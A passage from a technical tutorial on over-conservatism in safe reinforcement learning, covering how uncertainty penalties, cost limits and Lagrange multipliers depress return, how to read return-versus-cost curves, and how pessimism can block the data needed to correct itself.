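The same log can also reveal a miscalibrated uncertainty estimate. Uncertainty should be small on routes the agent has followed hundreds of times. If it is large there too, the estimate may include noise in the environment, or its scale may be wrong. Bethell and colleagues plot their critic's error against its uncertainty and find that the two rise together almost without exception. This is good evidence that the estimate ranks predictions correctly, but not that its scale is right, since doubling every uncertainty would double the penalty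 without changing the ranking. Checking the scale requires a calibration test, and a test on held-out data from familiar states may reveal little about calibration in the states the agent avoids.

### Replan without the penalty, inside the model only

The next step is to rerun the planner with κ = 0 on states from the log, keeping the model, cost limit, planning horizon and random seed the same, and to record the best plan's predicted return and cost without executing it. When Ma and colleagues executed κ = 0 plans in simulation, the agent violated the limit in 80 of 100 training episodes on the running task and 184 of about 200 on the racing task.

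A further replan with the limit removed as well helps to separate the remaining causes.

| Best predicted return | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rises when κ = 0 | The penalty excludes plans that look better |
| Rises only when the limit is removed too | The limit is tight, or the model overestimates cost |
| Stays low in both cases | The agent has not learned the task, the reward is sparse, or the planner looks too short a way ahead |

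A tight cost limit can produce very low returns even in agents with no pessimism. On PointButton1 with a limit of 10, the best multiplier Spoor and colleagues found in a sweep gave a return of 0.28 at a cost of 11.39, slightly over the limit. An automatically updated multiplier met the limit with a return of 0.47. With a limit of 25, an agent got a return of 5.41 without exceeding it. Spoor and colleagues measure how restrictive a limit is by the slope of the best return plotted against allowed cost. A steep slope at the current limit suggests that the limit accounts for much of the low return. But their curves show only the returns PPO achieved, and a better algorithm might get a higher return at the same cost.

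If the return stays low even without a cost limit, the recorded data may not contain the main reward. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the rewards in Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, as having a small part for moving towards the goal and a large part for reaching it. If an agent has never reached the goal, its model has had no data on the large part. A planner that looks 30 steps ahead will also miss a goal 200 steps away, however good its model. If the data do contain successes but the planner can't reproduce them, a failure to learn is more likely.

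A rise in predicted return can also be misleading, because setting κ = 0 brings back the optimizer's curse. In the car example, replanning would predict a return of 14 for the unsafe route close to a tire, although the best safe route earns only 10. Removing the penalty can even lower the actual return. On the racing task, Ma and colleagues' agent earned 26.9 with κ = 0 and 35.4 with κ = 0.1, possibly because the small penalty kept the planner away from errors in the model.

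An unchanged return doesn't completely rule out pessimism either. If the penalty kept the agent away from the reward from the start, the model can't predict that reward, and only data from the avoided states could reveal the lost return.

### Read the multiplier over time

If the agent has a Lagrange multiplier, plot it alongside measured cost for the whole of training. The usual update is

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_c-C)\big),$$

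where $k$ counts updates and η is the multiplier's learning rate. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is therefore a running sum of past excess cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute its lag and overshoot to this: λ responds slowly when the policy changes, and it can swing widely even when the agent could meet the constraint.

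The typical sign is that cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart. λ keeps rising until cost falls back to the limit, so it peaks just as the agent becomes safe. The high multiplier then pushes cost well below the limit, and the agent looks frozen until λ has come down. Someone who evaluates only the last saved policy may happen to test it during this period of low cost. In Bethell and colleagues' training runs, PID-Lagrangian's average cost on CarButton1 was 4.50, close to the limit, but the deployed agent incurred no cost.

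When the cost limit is low, λ falls slowly after a high-cost episode. With $C=5$, an episode that costs 105 adds 100η to λ. A frozen agent has zero cost, so each of its episodes subtracts 5η, and λ takes 20 episodes to return to its earlier value.

The raw value of λ means little without the scale of reward and cost. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ has to be ten times as large to have the same effect. Comparing the size of the reward slope with that of the cost slope multiplied by λ is more informative. Stooke and colleagues plot $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the share of the weight that falls on cost. On a task with a four-legged robot, a high multiplier learning rate of 0.1 removed the oscillations in cost but made this share swing between its extremes, and the return fell. A rate of 0.001 with a term proportional to the current excess cost kept the share fairly steady and the return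 high. PID control adds such a term and another for how fast cost is rising, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it remains sensitive to the chosen weights, so a PID-controlled multiplier can still be badly tuned.

The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a common software toolkit, warns that a large initial λ or learning rate can also lead to low reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise warns of slow learning. An initial spike in λ followed by a long decline fits this cause.

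If λ has been near zero for a long time while the agent stays inactive, the multiplier isn't currently causing the inactivity. If λ keeps rising although measured cost is under the limit, its update probably uses an inflated cost estimate, so pessimism is acting through the multiplier. A steady, moderate λ is harder to interpret. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, methods with a multiplier struggled to learn reward on robot arms, while hierarchical methods did well on both reward and safety. Choosing the right kind of agent for the task may matter more than tuning λ.

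### Compare with the best policy under the true dynamics

Researchers can measure over-conservatism directly in a simulator by finding the best policy that meets the true cost limit and the best policy that also meets the limit under the agent's pessimistic cost estimates. The difference between the two policies' returns is the loss from over-conservatism. If the agent's own return is lower than the second policy's, that further shortfall has other causes, such as errors in the agent's reward predictions.

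In Ma and colleagues' gridworld, a linear program finds the best policy exactly. Their agent with adjustable κ had a higher average return than that policy in the first round, probably because some of the agent's first policies broke the cost limit, which makes the comparison unfair for that round.

For larger tasks, the search is approximate and can take a lot of compute. Spoor and colleagues trained 250 agents per task to trace return against cost. Each agent took about 23 processor-core hours, for a total of 5,750 hours per task. Diagnosing an agent at one cost limit needs far fewer runs than tracing the entire curve. The search may still miss the best policy, and the simulator may be wrong about the very states where the agent lacks data. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the agent is close to the best it could safely do, while a large gap is stronger evidence of lost return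 if the simulator predicts cost well.

### A worked diagnosis

The logs in this example are invented. A warehouse robot receives a reward of 1 for each bin it delivers and a cost of 1 for each collision, with a cost limit of 2.0 per shift. Its planner uses κ = 1 and takes some candidate plans from a policy trained with a multiplier on measured cost. The robot delivers 3.0 bins per shift, but its operators had expected about 5.

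| Check | Invented log |
|---|---|
| Slack | Mean cost 0.4 over 50 shifts, standard error 0.1; slack 1.6 |
| Rejected plans with a higher predicted return | 52 in total; 12 exceed the limit without the penalty, 40 only with it |
| Median cost of those 40 plans | 1.1 predicted, 2.8 after the penalty |
| Best predicted return in the model | 3.2 with κ = 1; 5.9 with κ = 0; 6.4 with no limit either |
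| Multiplier | Peak of 1.8 at shift 90; zero since shift 400 of 900 |
| Best return in the simulator | 4.9 within the true limit; 3.3 if plans must also pass the inflated test |

The slack is large, but a robot that had learned little would have slack too. The rejected plans suggest that the penalty is the cause, because nearly all 40 cross one aisle that the robot has entered on only three shifts. In the model, removing the penalty adds 2.7 bins and removing the limit as well adds only another 0.5, so a tight limit is at most a minor cause. Searching in the model also finds plans that deliver more bins, which makes sparse reward and a failure to learn unlikely. The multiplier overshot early in training, but it has been at zero for the last 500 shifts.

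In the simulator, the robot's over-conservatism comes to 4.9 − 3.3 = 1.6 bins per shift. The robot actually delivers 3.0 bins, and the 0.3 difference between that and 3.3 must have another cause. This assumes the simulator is accurate in the unfamiliar aisle, which the operators would still have to check.

They also run the 40 rejected plans in the simulator, where 27 meet the limit and 13 exceed it. The model underestimates the cost by a median of 0.5, far less than the typical penalty of 1.7, but by more than 1.7 on four plans. The uncertainty estimate is therefore not clearly too large. The plan predicted to yield 5.9 bins with κ = 0 yields 4.6 in the simulator at a cost of 2.9, so switching off the penalty on the real robot would probably have led to a violation.

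## Measuring return against violations

The warehouse operators compared only two settings, κ = 1 and κ = 0. To choose a penalty, a designer needs to see how much return falls with each increase in caution, which requires plotting several settings together. The usual plot has cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical one. One point dominates another if its return is at least as high, its cost is no higher, and at least one of the two is strictly better. The undominated points form the Pareto curve, along which return can't rise without more cost.

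### Drawing the curve

To measure the trade-off, an experimenter varies one setting and holds everything else fixed, including the amount of training data. For κ, values spaced by a roughly constant ratio, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, make sense because the useful range differs a lot between tasks. The experimenter trains several agents at each value, each from a different random seed, then runs every trained agent without exploration noise for many episodes and records each episode's return and cost. A plot of return against cost shows the mean for each value with the individual agents around it, and a vertical line marks the cost limit.

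The best setting is the highest point on or to the left of that line. Points to the right violate the cost limit, whatever their return. Because the designer chooses the setting using noisy measurements, the optimizer's curse applies here too, and some of its measured return or low cost is probably due to luck. Retraining with new seeds gives a fairer estimate.

### What the sweep varies

A designer can vary κ at a fixed limit, vary the limit at a fixed κ, or compare different algorithms. Papers often plot the results in the same way, even though these comparisons test different things.

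In the earlier car example, if the limit stays at 0.5 and κ rises from 0, the car moves from the route close to a tire to the gap, then to the detour, and finally stands still. If κ stays at 1 and the limit rises from 0.05, the car stands still at first, then takes the detour once the limit reaches 0.15, the gap at 0.70 and the close route at 0.95. Both sweeps produce the same four points, but the close route, whose true cost is 0.80, violates the limit only in the first sweep.

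At a limit of 0.5, the pessimistic car earns a return of 6, while a car using the true costs would earn 10. The limit sweep also fails to show this loss when return is plotted only against measured cost, because both cars would trace the same curve. Plotting return against the limit as well makes the loss visible.

Varying κ therefore measures how much return is lost to pessimism, while varying the limit mainly measures how much is lost to the limit itself. Spoor and colleagues' return curves show the effect of the limit, since their agents had no uncertainty penalty.

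A plot of return against violations can show that one algorithm dominates another, but the algorithms differ in many ways at once, and each point also depends on how the experimenters configured the algorithm. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) compared its method, COX-Q, with several others, including CAL, which learns conservative cost estimates. CAL originally updated its networks 20 times per environment step. Li and colleagues used one update per step because they found that a high rate quickly made the policy over-conservative when costs were only 0 or 1. At the original rate, CAL would have appeared at a different point on the plot.

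### Which cost to count

An agent that is safe after training may have caused many accidents during training. In a simulated road intersection, Li and colleagues counted more unsafe events during training for COX-Q (1,123) than for CAL (739), but COX-Q had fewer collisions in 2,000 test runs afterwards (12, compared with 23 for CAL). They trained each method only once, so the order could easily change.

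Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost at any point in training, together with the agent's final improvement over its starting policy. The largest cost shows whether training had an unsafe phase, even if the final agent is safe. But they estimate each cost as an average over 128 runs, so a few very bad runs may still go unnoticed.

Average cost and the share of runs over the limit can also lead to different conclusions. On CarGoal1, where the limit is 1.0, Bethell and colleagues ran each trained agent ten times. The agent with the conservative critic had a mean cost of 2.00 ± 6.00, and the agent with their own critic had 0.70 ± 2.10. Because costs can't be negative, these means and standard deviations are possible only if the first agent had one run with a cost of 20 and nine with none, and the second had one with a cost of 7 and nine with none. Both agents therefore exceeded the limit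 in one run out of ten, but only the second had an average within it.

Ten runs are too few to estimate an agent's violation rate well. Even an agent with no violations in ten runs could have a true violation rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 runs without a violation to bring that upper bound below 5%.

A reported reduction in "violations" may be a reduction in average cost. Bethell and colleagues claim to reduce safety violations by about 40%. This matches the fall in average cost compared with DDPG, an agent with no safety mechanism, from 9.50 to 6.02 on CarButton1 and from 10.30 to 6.32 on CarButton2. These averages don't show how many episodes exceeded the limit.

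### A worked example on CarButton2

Bethell and colleagues plot average reward against average cost for different algorithms. The table lists six of these algorithms on CarButton2, in order of cost. The values are averages over training, and the cost limit is 5.0. CPO enforces the constraint within each policy update.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID-Lagrangian | 1.30 ± 2.61 | 3.40 ± 4.77 | No |
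| Standard critic | 2.48 ± 3.32 | 4.04 ± 4.46 | No |
| RCPO | 3.67 ± 3.18 | 4.58 ± 3.72 | No |
| Bethell and colleagues' critic | 7.69 ± 0.62 | 6.32 ± 2.23 | No |
| Conservative critic | 6.45 ± 2.44 | 6.49 ± 3.19 | Yes |
| CPO | 7.56 ± 0.79 | 9.05 ± 2.80 | Yes |

A method in the list is undominated if its reward is higher than every reward above it. The first four methods meet this condition, but Bethell and colleagues' critic dominates the conservative critic and CPO because it has a higher reward and a lower cost than either.

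On CarButton2, three of the four undominated methods are within the cost limit, and RCPO has the highest reward of the three. Bethell and colleagues' critic gets more than twice RCPO's reward, but its average cost is 26% over the limit, so it doesn't solve the constrained problem. Bethell and colleagues conclude that their critic balances reward and cost better than any other method on every task, which may be a fair description of the trade-off.

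A designer can meet a limit on average cost without making the car drive more safely. Suppose the averages described fixed policies, and the designer used Bethell and colleagues' critic in 79% of episodes and left the car parked in the rest. The average cost would be 5.0 and the average reward about 6.1, well above RCPO's 3.67, but each episode in which the car drives would be just as dangerous as it was without the parked episodes. If the limit is meant to protect people in every episode, the designer should compare the share of episodes over the limit rather than the average cost.

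RCPO's place within the limit during training was no guide to the finished agent, which drove recklessly in the deployment runs described earlier.

### What five runs can settle

The error bars are hard to interpret because Bethell and colleagues call them standard errors in the text and standard deviations in the plot's caption. With five runs, a standard deviation is 2.2 times the standard error. The ± values in the deployment results must be standard deviations, because ten non-negative costs with a mean of 2.00 can't have a standard error of 6.00. The training results may also use standard deviations.

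If the ± values are standard deviations across runs, the 95% interval for cost is about 0 to 9.2 for RCPO and 3.6 to 9.1 for Bethell and colleagues' critic. Both intervals contain the limit of 5.0. If the ± values are standard errors, the intervals are more than twice as wide. Either way, five runs are too few to establish that RCPO meets the limit or that the other critic exceeds it. The difference in reward between the two, 4.02, is barely distinguishable from chance if the ± values are standard deviations, and indistinguishable from it if they are standard errors.

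The average over seeds may also match none of the trained agents. For example, RCPO's reward of 3.67 ± 3.18 could come from some runs near 7 and others near 0. Plotting each seed as a separate point would show whether it does.

### Return falls as κ rises

Ma and colleagues varied κ with the limit fixed at 0.1, the sweep most relevant to over-conservatism. In 100 random gridworlds, they counted how many of the 30 policies in each training run violated the limit.

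| Fixed κ | Return | Cost | Violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 ± 10.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 ± 8.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 ± 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 ± 2.5 |

With κ = 0, about a third of the policies broke the cost limit during training. A plot of return against final cost doesn't show this, so κ = 0 looks best there, with the highest return and an average cost within the limit. Raising κ to 0.1 cut violations by 93% and return by 9%, which many designers would consider a good trade.

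With every non-zero fixed weight, the average cost was below the limit from the second round on, but violations kept accumulating. The average covers 100 different worlds, so low costs in some worlds offset costs above the limit in others. Ma and colleagues suggest that the same weight was too small in some worlds and too large in others. A low average across worlds therefore doesn't assure a designer with a single robot that it will stay within the limit.

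The sweep on the two larger tasks, HalfCheetah and Car-Racing, covers a wider range of weights. HalfCheetah, the running robot, has a limit of 152, and Car-Racing has a limit of zero skids. Training lasted 100 episodes on HalfCheetah and 200 on Car-Racing.

| Fixed κ | HalfCheetah: return, cost, violations | Car-Racing: return, cost, violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588; 198.1; 80 | 26.9; 9.3; 184 |
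| 0.1 | 1,774; 179.9; 70 | 35.4; 2.3; 149 |
| 1 | 1,093; 111.5; 0 | 6.2; 0.4; 30 |
| 10 | −37; 5.4; 0 | 1.0; 0.4; 52 |

At κ = 10, the agent learned almost nothing useful on either task. A little pessimism can still help, since κ = 0.1 gave higher return and lower cost than κ = 0 on both tasks.

On Car-Racing, raising κ from 1 to 10 lowered the return without lowering the final cost, and violations rose from 30 to 52. That rise may be noise, because the final figures have no error bars and there were probably only three runs per setting, as every violation count for the planner ends in .0, .3 or .7 before rounding.

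The weights tested are also too far apart to show which is best. On HalfCheetah, the cost limit of 152 lies between the costs at κ = 0.1 and κ = 1, and linear interpolation between those two points gives a return of about 1,500 at the limit. The version that adjusts κ during training had a return of 1,456 at a cost of 144. A fixed weight of about 0.3 might have done as well, so this sweep is weak evidence that adjusting κ improves the final policy on that task.

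On Car-Racing, the adjusted version and κ = 1 both ended with a cost of 0.4, but the adjusted version had a much higher return, 21.7. It also had 93 violations during training, compared with 30 for κ = 1. The adjusted version is clearly better if only the final results matter, though κ = 1 might be preferable when every violation during training counts.

Part of the loss on HalfCheetah comes from the task itself. The reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and the cost is speed, so the robot can't lower its cost without giving up return. For weights from 0 to 1, the return is between 8 and 10 times the cost, so leaving any of the cost budget unused loses a lot of return, whatever the cause.

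### A flatter curve with a policy to fall back on

Wendl and colleagues' agent seems much less sensitive to pessimism. In their 2026 sweep on a cartpole task, stronger pessimism apparently reduced return only slightly. The two papers differ in several ways that could explain the contrast.

Ma and colleagues' planner falls back on the plans with the lowest inflated cost, while Wendl and colleagues' agent falls back on its cautious policy. As the weight grows, the agent switches earlier, but its return can't fall much below the cautious policy's.

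The two methods also apply the penalty to different steps. Ma and colleagues add it to every step of a candidate plan. Wendl and colleagues estimate the cost of taking one new action and then following the cautious policy. If that policy soon leads back to familiar states, most of the later steps add little to the penalty.

The uncertainty estimates differ too. On HalfCheetah, Ma and colleagues penalise predicted noise, whereas Wendl and colleagues use ensemble disagreement. Wendl and colleagues also reward their agent for visiting uncertain states, which may reduce the penalty faster. In their image-based cartpole task, the agent has to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted range, so high return doesn't require high cost, unlike on HalfCheetah.

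Neither the uncertainty estimate nor the task can be the whole explanation. On Car-Racing, Ma and colleagues used ensemble disagreement, and a car can drive well without skidding, yet κ = 10 still prevented learning. The cautious policy and the narrower use of the penalty are therefore more likely causes. Repeating the sweep after giving Ma and colleagues' planner the same kind of fallback policy would test this.

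The two sweeps may also cover different strengths of pessimism. A weight of 10 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the uncertainty it multiplies. For images, Ma and colleagues describe multiplying the ensemble's variance by 10,000, but their list of settings gives 100,000. A curve can look flat because even the strongest setting was mild. Plotting the average surcharge per episode as a fraction of the cost limit would make such sweeps easier to compare.

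Even a truly flat curve may only mean the fallback policy was already good. On the real race car, the starting policy earned about half as much return as the trained agent, so pessimism strong enough to keep the agent on that policy would roughly halve the return. Such a sweep should include the fallback policy as a separate point.

### What the plot leaves out

Safety results need a success rate beside them, because counting only violations can make a stalled agent look like the safest one. In an overtaking task, Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with ORAC, an earlier exploration method. ORAC had 97 collisions in 2,000 runs and COX-Q had 99, a difference well within chance. But ORAC's car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds in 887 runs, while COX-Q's car never ran out of time. About half of ORAC's runs succeeded, compared with about 95% of COX-Q's. Li and colleagues used their own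 type of critic with both methods, so this difference is not evidence about the penalty weight.

Which method performs best can depend on the choice of task. The table compares all eight methods that Bethell and colleagues trained, including DDPG and a reduced version of their own critic, by the same rule of highest reward within the limit.

| Task | Highest reward within the limit | Methods within the limit |
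|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | Bethell and colleagues' critic | 1 of 8 |
| CarGoal2 | PID-Lagrangian | 1 of 8 |
| CarButton1 | PID-Lagrangian | 1 of 8 |
| CarButton2 | RCPO | 3 of 8 |
| FetchReach | Bethell and colleagues' critic | 7 of 8 |
| HalfCheetah | None | 0 of 8 |

Some of these wins mean little. On CarGoal2, PID-Lagrangian wins with a reward of 5.88 at a cost of 4.94, while Bethell and colleagues' critic gets a reward of 8.84 but loses because its cost of 5.05 is 0.05 over the limit. That excess is tiny compared with an error bar of 1.27, so a sensible designer would run more seeds before rejecting the agent with the higher reward. On CarGoal1, all eight methods have rewards between 6.40 and 6.60 and costs between 0.96 and 1.21. Even DDPG, which ignores cost, exceeds the limit by only 0.05, so the task hardly tests how a method handles a limit.

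An agent can also have a low cost because it isn't skilled enough to do anything unsafe. In Li and colleagues' humanoid task, cost arises only above a certain speed, and the methods they compared with COX-Q had costs close to zero because none of them learned to walk that fast. Before drawing a curve, it is worth checking that an agent trained without the cost limit would clearly exceed it.

A plot of final results also omits the return lost while the agent was learning. Suppose the car takes the detour for 100 runs before it learns that the gap between the tires is safe. It loses 4 units of return each time, or 400 in total, but its final point on the plot is the same as if it had taken the gap from the start. Wendl and colleagues measure this loss by summing regret over all episodes.

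An average over all of training includes the early losses but doesn't show when they happened. Bethell and colleagues report that on CarButton2, the agent with the standard critic had almost stopped pressing buttons by about episode 1,000. Its average reward of 2.48 therefore combines a period when it worked with a long period when it mostly failed. Plotting cumulative return and cumulative violations against episode number would show when the agent stalled and how many violations it had by then.

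## Whether pessimism prevents the data that would correct it

The car that took the detour for 100 runs gave up 400 units of return before it learned that the gap between the tires was safe. But it could only have learned this by driving through the gap, which the penalty ruled out. An agent that collects data only from behaviour that passes the inflated test may never get the data that would lower its other penalties.

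An unfamiliar route carries a large penalty, which pushes its estimated cost above the limit, so the agent avoids it. The agent then collects no data about the route, the penalty stays just as large, and the agent avoids the route again. If the model instead underestimates a route's cost, the agent takes the route, incurs the true cost and refits the model. This corrects the error, although it may take an accident to do so.

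### Self-confirming policies

Let $D_n$ be the agent's data after it has followed a policy $\pi$ for $n$ further episodes, and let $\tilde J_c(\pi';D_n)$ be the inflated cost of a policy $\pi'$ given those data. The policy $\pi$ is self-confirming if, for every $n$,

$$\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi':\;\tilde J_c(\pi';D_n)\le C} J_r(\pi').$$

In words, $\pi$ is the best policy under the penalised model, and its own data never change the penalties that exclude the alternatives.

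A self-confirming policy may still be the right one. The agent gives up return only if some alternative it excluded has a higher return and would actually meet the cost limit.

The frozen car from the first example is in such a trap. With κ at 10, the detour's inflated cost after $n$ runs is $0.10+10/\sqrt n$, which falls to the limit of 0.5 at 625 runs. The car has data from 400 runs and needs 225 more before the detour is allowed, but it collects no driving data while it stands still.

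### Two routes and a limit of 3

A simpler invented example shows when an agent can escape. The cost limit is 3, and the penalty is $\kappa u$, with $\kappa=4$ and $u=1/\sqrt n$ for a route taken $n$ times. Route A has a return of 4 and a cost of 1, and the agent has taken it so often that its penalty is negligible. Route B has a return of 10 and a true cost of 2, which the model predicts correctly. But the agent has taken Route B only four times, so its penalty is $4/\sqrt4=2$ and its inflated cost is 4, above the limit.

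B would pass after 16 runs in total, when its penalty falls to 1. But an agent that must pick one route always takes A, so it never makes the 12 more runs that B needs.

If the limit applies to expected cost, the agent can choose between the routes at random. Taking B with probability $p$ gives an expected inflated cost of $(1-p)\times1+p\times4$, which stays within 3 as long as $p$ is at most two thirds. The agent can then drive B on two runs out of three on average, and each of those runs lowers the penalty.

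| Runs on B so far | Penalty on B | Inflated cost of B | Largest share of runs on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 67% |
| 9 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 86% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 100% |

On average, the agent needs about 14 runs to collect the missing 12 on B. Even if the model is wrong about B, the agent stays within the limit as long as B's true cost is at most 4. But if the true cost is 4, every run on B costs 4, so a designer who needs each run to cost at most 3 can't allow the mixture.

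With $c_A$ for the cost of A and $\tilde c_B$ for the inflated cost of B, the largest share of runs on B is

$$p=\frac{C-c_A}{\tilde c_B-c_A},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. The numerator is the slack on the familiar route. Suppose the limit is zero, both routes are truly free of cost, and only B has a penalty. The slack is then zero and so is $p$. Any penalty on B, however small, closes this exit too.

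### What opens the loop and what keeps it shut

Random choice helps only if the agent actually acts at random. A planner that carries out its single best plan will take A every time. Even if an agent's optimal policy is random, a later step in its code may remove the randomness. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, found that following random policies sometimes led to aimless wandering, so when their optimal policy gave several actions a positive probability, their explorer took the safest of them. Applied to the two routes, this rule would turn a policy that takes B in two thirds of runs into one that always takes A. It is worth checking for a step like this before relying on random choice to escape the loop.

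Action noise can also produce the missing runs. If an agent that intends to take A ends up on B in 1% of runs, it needs about 1,200 runs to collect 12 on B. But noise usually acts on single steps, and an unfamiliar region may lie several steps away. If reaching B takes five unlikely actions in a row, each with a 10% probability, the agent gets there once in 100,000 runs and needs about 1.2 million runs for 12 visits.

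With some models, data on A also reduces uncertainty about B. In a Gaussian process, the size of the reduction depends on the correlation ρ between the model's errors on the two routes. Unlimited data on A would multiply the uncertainty about B by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For B to be allowed, its penalty has to halve from 2 to 1, which requires a correlation of at least 0.87. At ρ = 0.9, the penalty can fall to 0.87, which is low enough. At ρ = 0.5, it never falls below 1.73, so B stays excluded however often the agent drives A. An agent that counts visits to each route separately, as in the original example, has a correlation of zero.

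Lowering κ can admit B without any new data, so it is the simplest remedy, but it also weakens the safety guarantee most directly.

A cost limit of zero is less of an obstacle if the planner accounts for uncertainty in the predicted states instead of adding it to the cost. In the pendulum task of As and colleagues, the limit was zero and an agent incurred a cost only when the pendulum's angular speed exceeded 6. Their planner simulated several possible trajectories for each plan and used the highest cost among them. A plan whose trajectories all stayed below 6 therefore had a pessimistic cost of zero, even though the model was uncertain, so the agent could explore much of the permitted range. Adding a fixed cost to every unfamiliar state would have ruled out the same plans.

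### When a safe set stops growing

An agent that tries to learn as much as it can from behaviour it already knows to be safe may still run out of options to add. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) identifies when this happens in safe Bayesian optimisation. In this setting, a program searches for the best result by testing one set of parameters at a time, and may test only parameters that satisfy an unknown constraint with high probability.

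They separate uncertainty about an untested option into a part that more safe data would remove and an irreducible part, $\eta(x;S)$. This is the standard deviation that would remain for option $x$ even if the program knew the constraint perfectly everywhere in the safe set $S$. Translated into costs, an option can join the safe set if

$$C-c(x)\ge\beta\,\big(\eta(x;S)+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $c(x)$ is its true cost, β plays the role of κ and ε is a small tolerance. The left side is how far the option's true cost lies below the limit. The option joins if this margin covers the penalty that remains after the program has learned all it can from the safe set.

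Each new member can supply data about further options, so the program applies the condition again to the enlarged set. Repeating this until nothing more can join gives the reachable safe set. Hübotter and colleagues prove that, after enough well-chosen tests, either the safe set has grown or no reachable option remains among those the program is trying to learn about. The proof assumes that the constraint is sufficiently smooth and that the starting set is safe and not empty. Because there are finitely many options, the safe set must eventually stop growing.

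This result depends on which routes the agent tests. Suppose the two-route example also has a route M, with a return of 3 and the same predicted cost, true cost and penalty as B. Errors on M have a correlation of 0.9 with errors on A and with errors on B, and errors on A and B have a correlation of 0.81. Enough data on A lowers the inflated cost of M to 2.87, which passes, but lowers that of B only to 3.17, which does not. Data on M would then lower B to 2.87 as well. But an agent that always takes the passing route with the highest return stays on A, which has a return of 4, and never drives M, even though M offers a safe way to reach B.

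Hübotter and colleagues found a similar failure in a one-dimensional experiment. Heuristic SafeOpt, which looks for tests that could enlarge the safe set in a single step, didn't expand the set far enough to reach the best option. Their own method, which also looks for tests that help only after several steps, did well.

Safe regions separated by unsafe ones are harder still to reach. In another one-dimensional test, the constraint had three safe peaks with unsafe stretches between them, and only two had points initially identified as safe by the model. Hübotter and colleagues' method found the third peak within 100 tests, but SafeOpt, an older method, did not. SafeOpt assumes a maximum rate at which the constraint can change with distance and extends safety outwards from known points, so it can never get past an unsafe point. Hübotter and colleagues' method could because its model's assumptions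 included a repeating wave, which made data from one peak informative about the others. If the model had assumed only that nearby points resemble each other, a wide enough unsafe stretch would have kept the third peak out of reach.

A program may never detect that it has stopped too early. Hübotter and colleagues note that there are usually some options whose safety it can't determine, and because it can't test them, it can't rule out that one of them is the best.

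In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) point out that, in general, no method can find the best safe option overall without ever testing an unsafe one. They therefore aim for the best option reachable from the starting point.

An agent can recover the return it loses to over-conservatism on reachable options by collecting better data, but it can't safely recover the return from unreachable ones unless the designer supplies outside data, a better model, another safe starting point or a weaker guarantee. The penalty also affects which options are reachable. In Hübotter and colleagues' theory, β grows as data accumulate, which makes the condition for reachability stricter, though they kept β at 10 in their quadcopter experiment.

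In that experiment, the program tuned four controller settings for a simulated quadcopter that had to stay at least half a metre above the ground. It found good settings without a violation in any of 25 runs with different random seeds. A method without a safe set violated the constraint an average of 1.6 times in its first 50 tests. This is good evidence that a program can expand its safe set without accidents when there are few parameters and it starts from a safe setting. But a neural-network policy has far more parameters, and the guarantee assumes a calibrated model.

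### A cautious explorer that stops short

In Moldovan and Abbeel's gridworlds, pessimism sometimes prevents the explorer from gathering the data that would correct it, and sometimes does not. Every square has a height from 1 to 5. The explorer can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, so a drop may strand it. When it enters a square, it sees the exact heights of the surrounding squares. Instead of a cost limit, safety requires that the explorer can return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level, whenever someone recalls it.

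In one of these worlds, the explorer at first rejected a move to the south-east because there was no known way back. After exploring elsewhere and seeing more of the map, it accepted the move. Data from permitted behaviour had changed the estimate for forbidden behaviour without any loosening of the safety requirement. Moldovan and Abbeel argue that learning about actions before trying them is critical for safe exploration.

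In another world, moving east was safe with a probability of 0.8, because only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back. At a safety level of 1, the explorer never moved east, although it had much more to learn there. The risk was real given the information it had, so a designer who requires certainty has to accept this result.

The explorer was also stricter than its safety level required. To keep the computation manageable, Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the true probability of getting back with a pessimistic bound, which doubled the estimated chance of failure in this world from 0.2 to 0.4. The explorer should therefore move east only at a safety level of about 0.6 or lower. At a level of 0.7, it would reject a move that meets the requirement, and so would never see the square that would settle the question.

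They also simulated a rover on a map of two square kilometres of Mars, for 15,000 steps at each safety level. The rover gained information by measuring the height of the ground. The table gives the reduction in entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in the rover's height map.

| Safety level | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| 0 (no safety requirement) | 3,214 |

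Lowering the required safety level from 0.98 to 0.70 gave the rover nearly five times as much information, which fits the claim that caution limits the data an agent collects. With no safety requirement, however, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least, less than half as much as the most cautious rover in the table. In randomly generated gridworlds, explorers also uncovered a larger share of the map with the safety requirement than without it.

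Pessimism therefore reduces data collection only if the agent would otherwise have survived to collect more. When a mistake would end exploration permanently, some caution increases the amount of data collected. The rover results come from one stretch of terrain and give one figure per safety level, so the size of the differences is uncertain. They also don't show whether the most cautious rover had stopped permanently or was only slower.

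### Greedy exploration is weaker evidence than it looks

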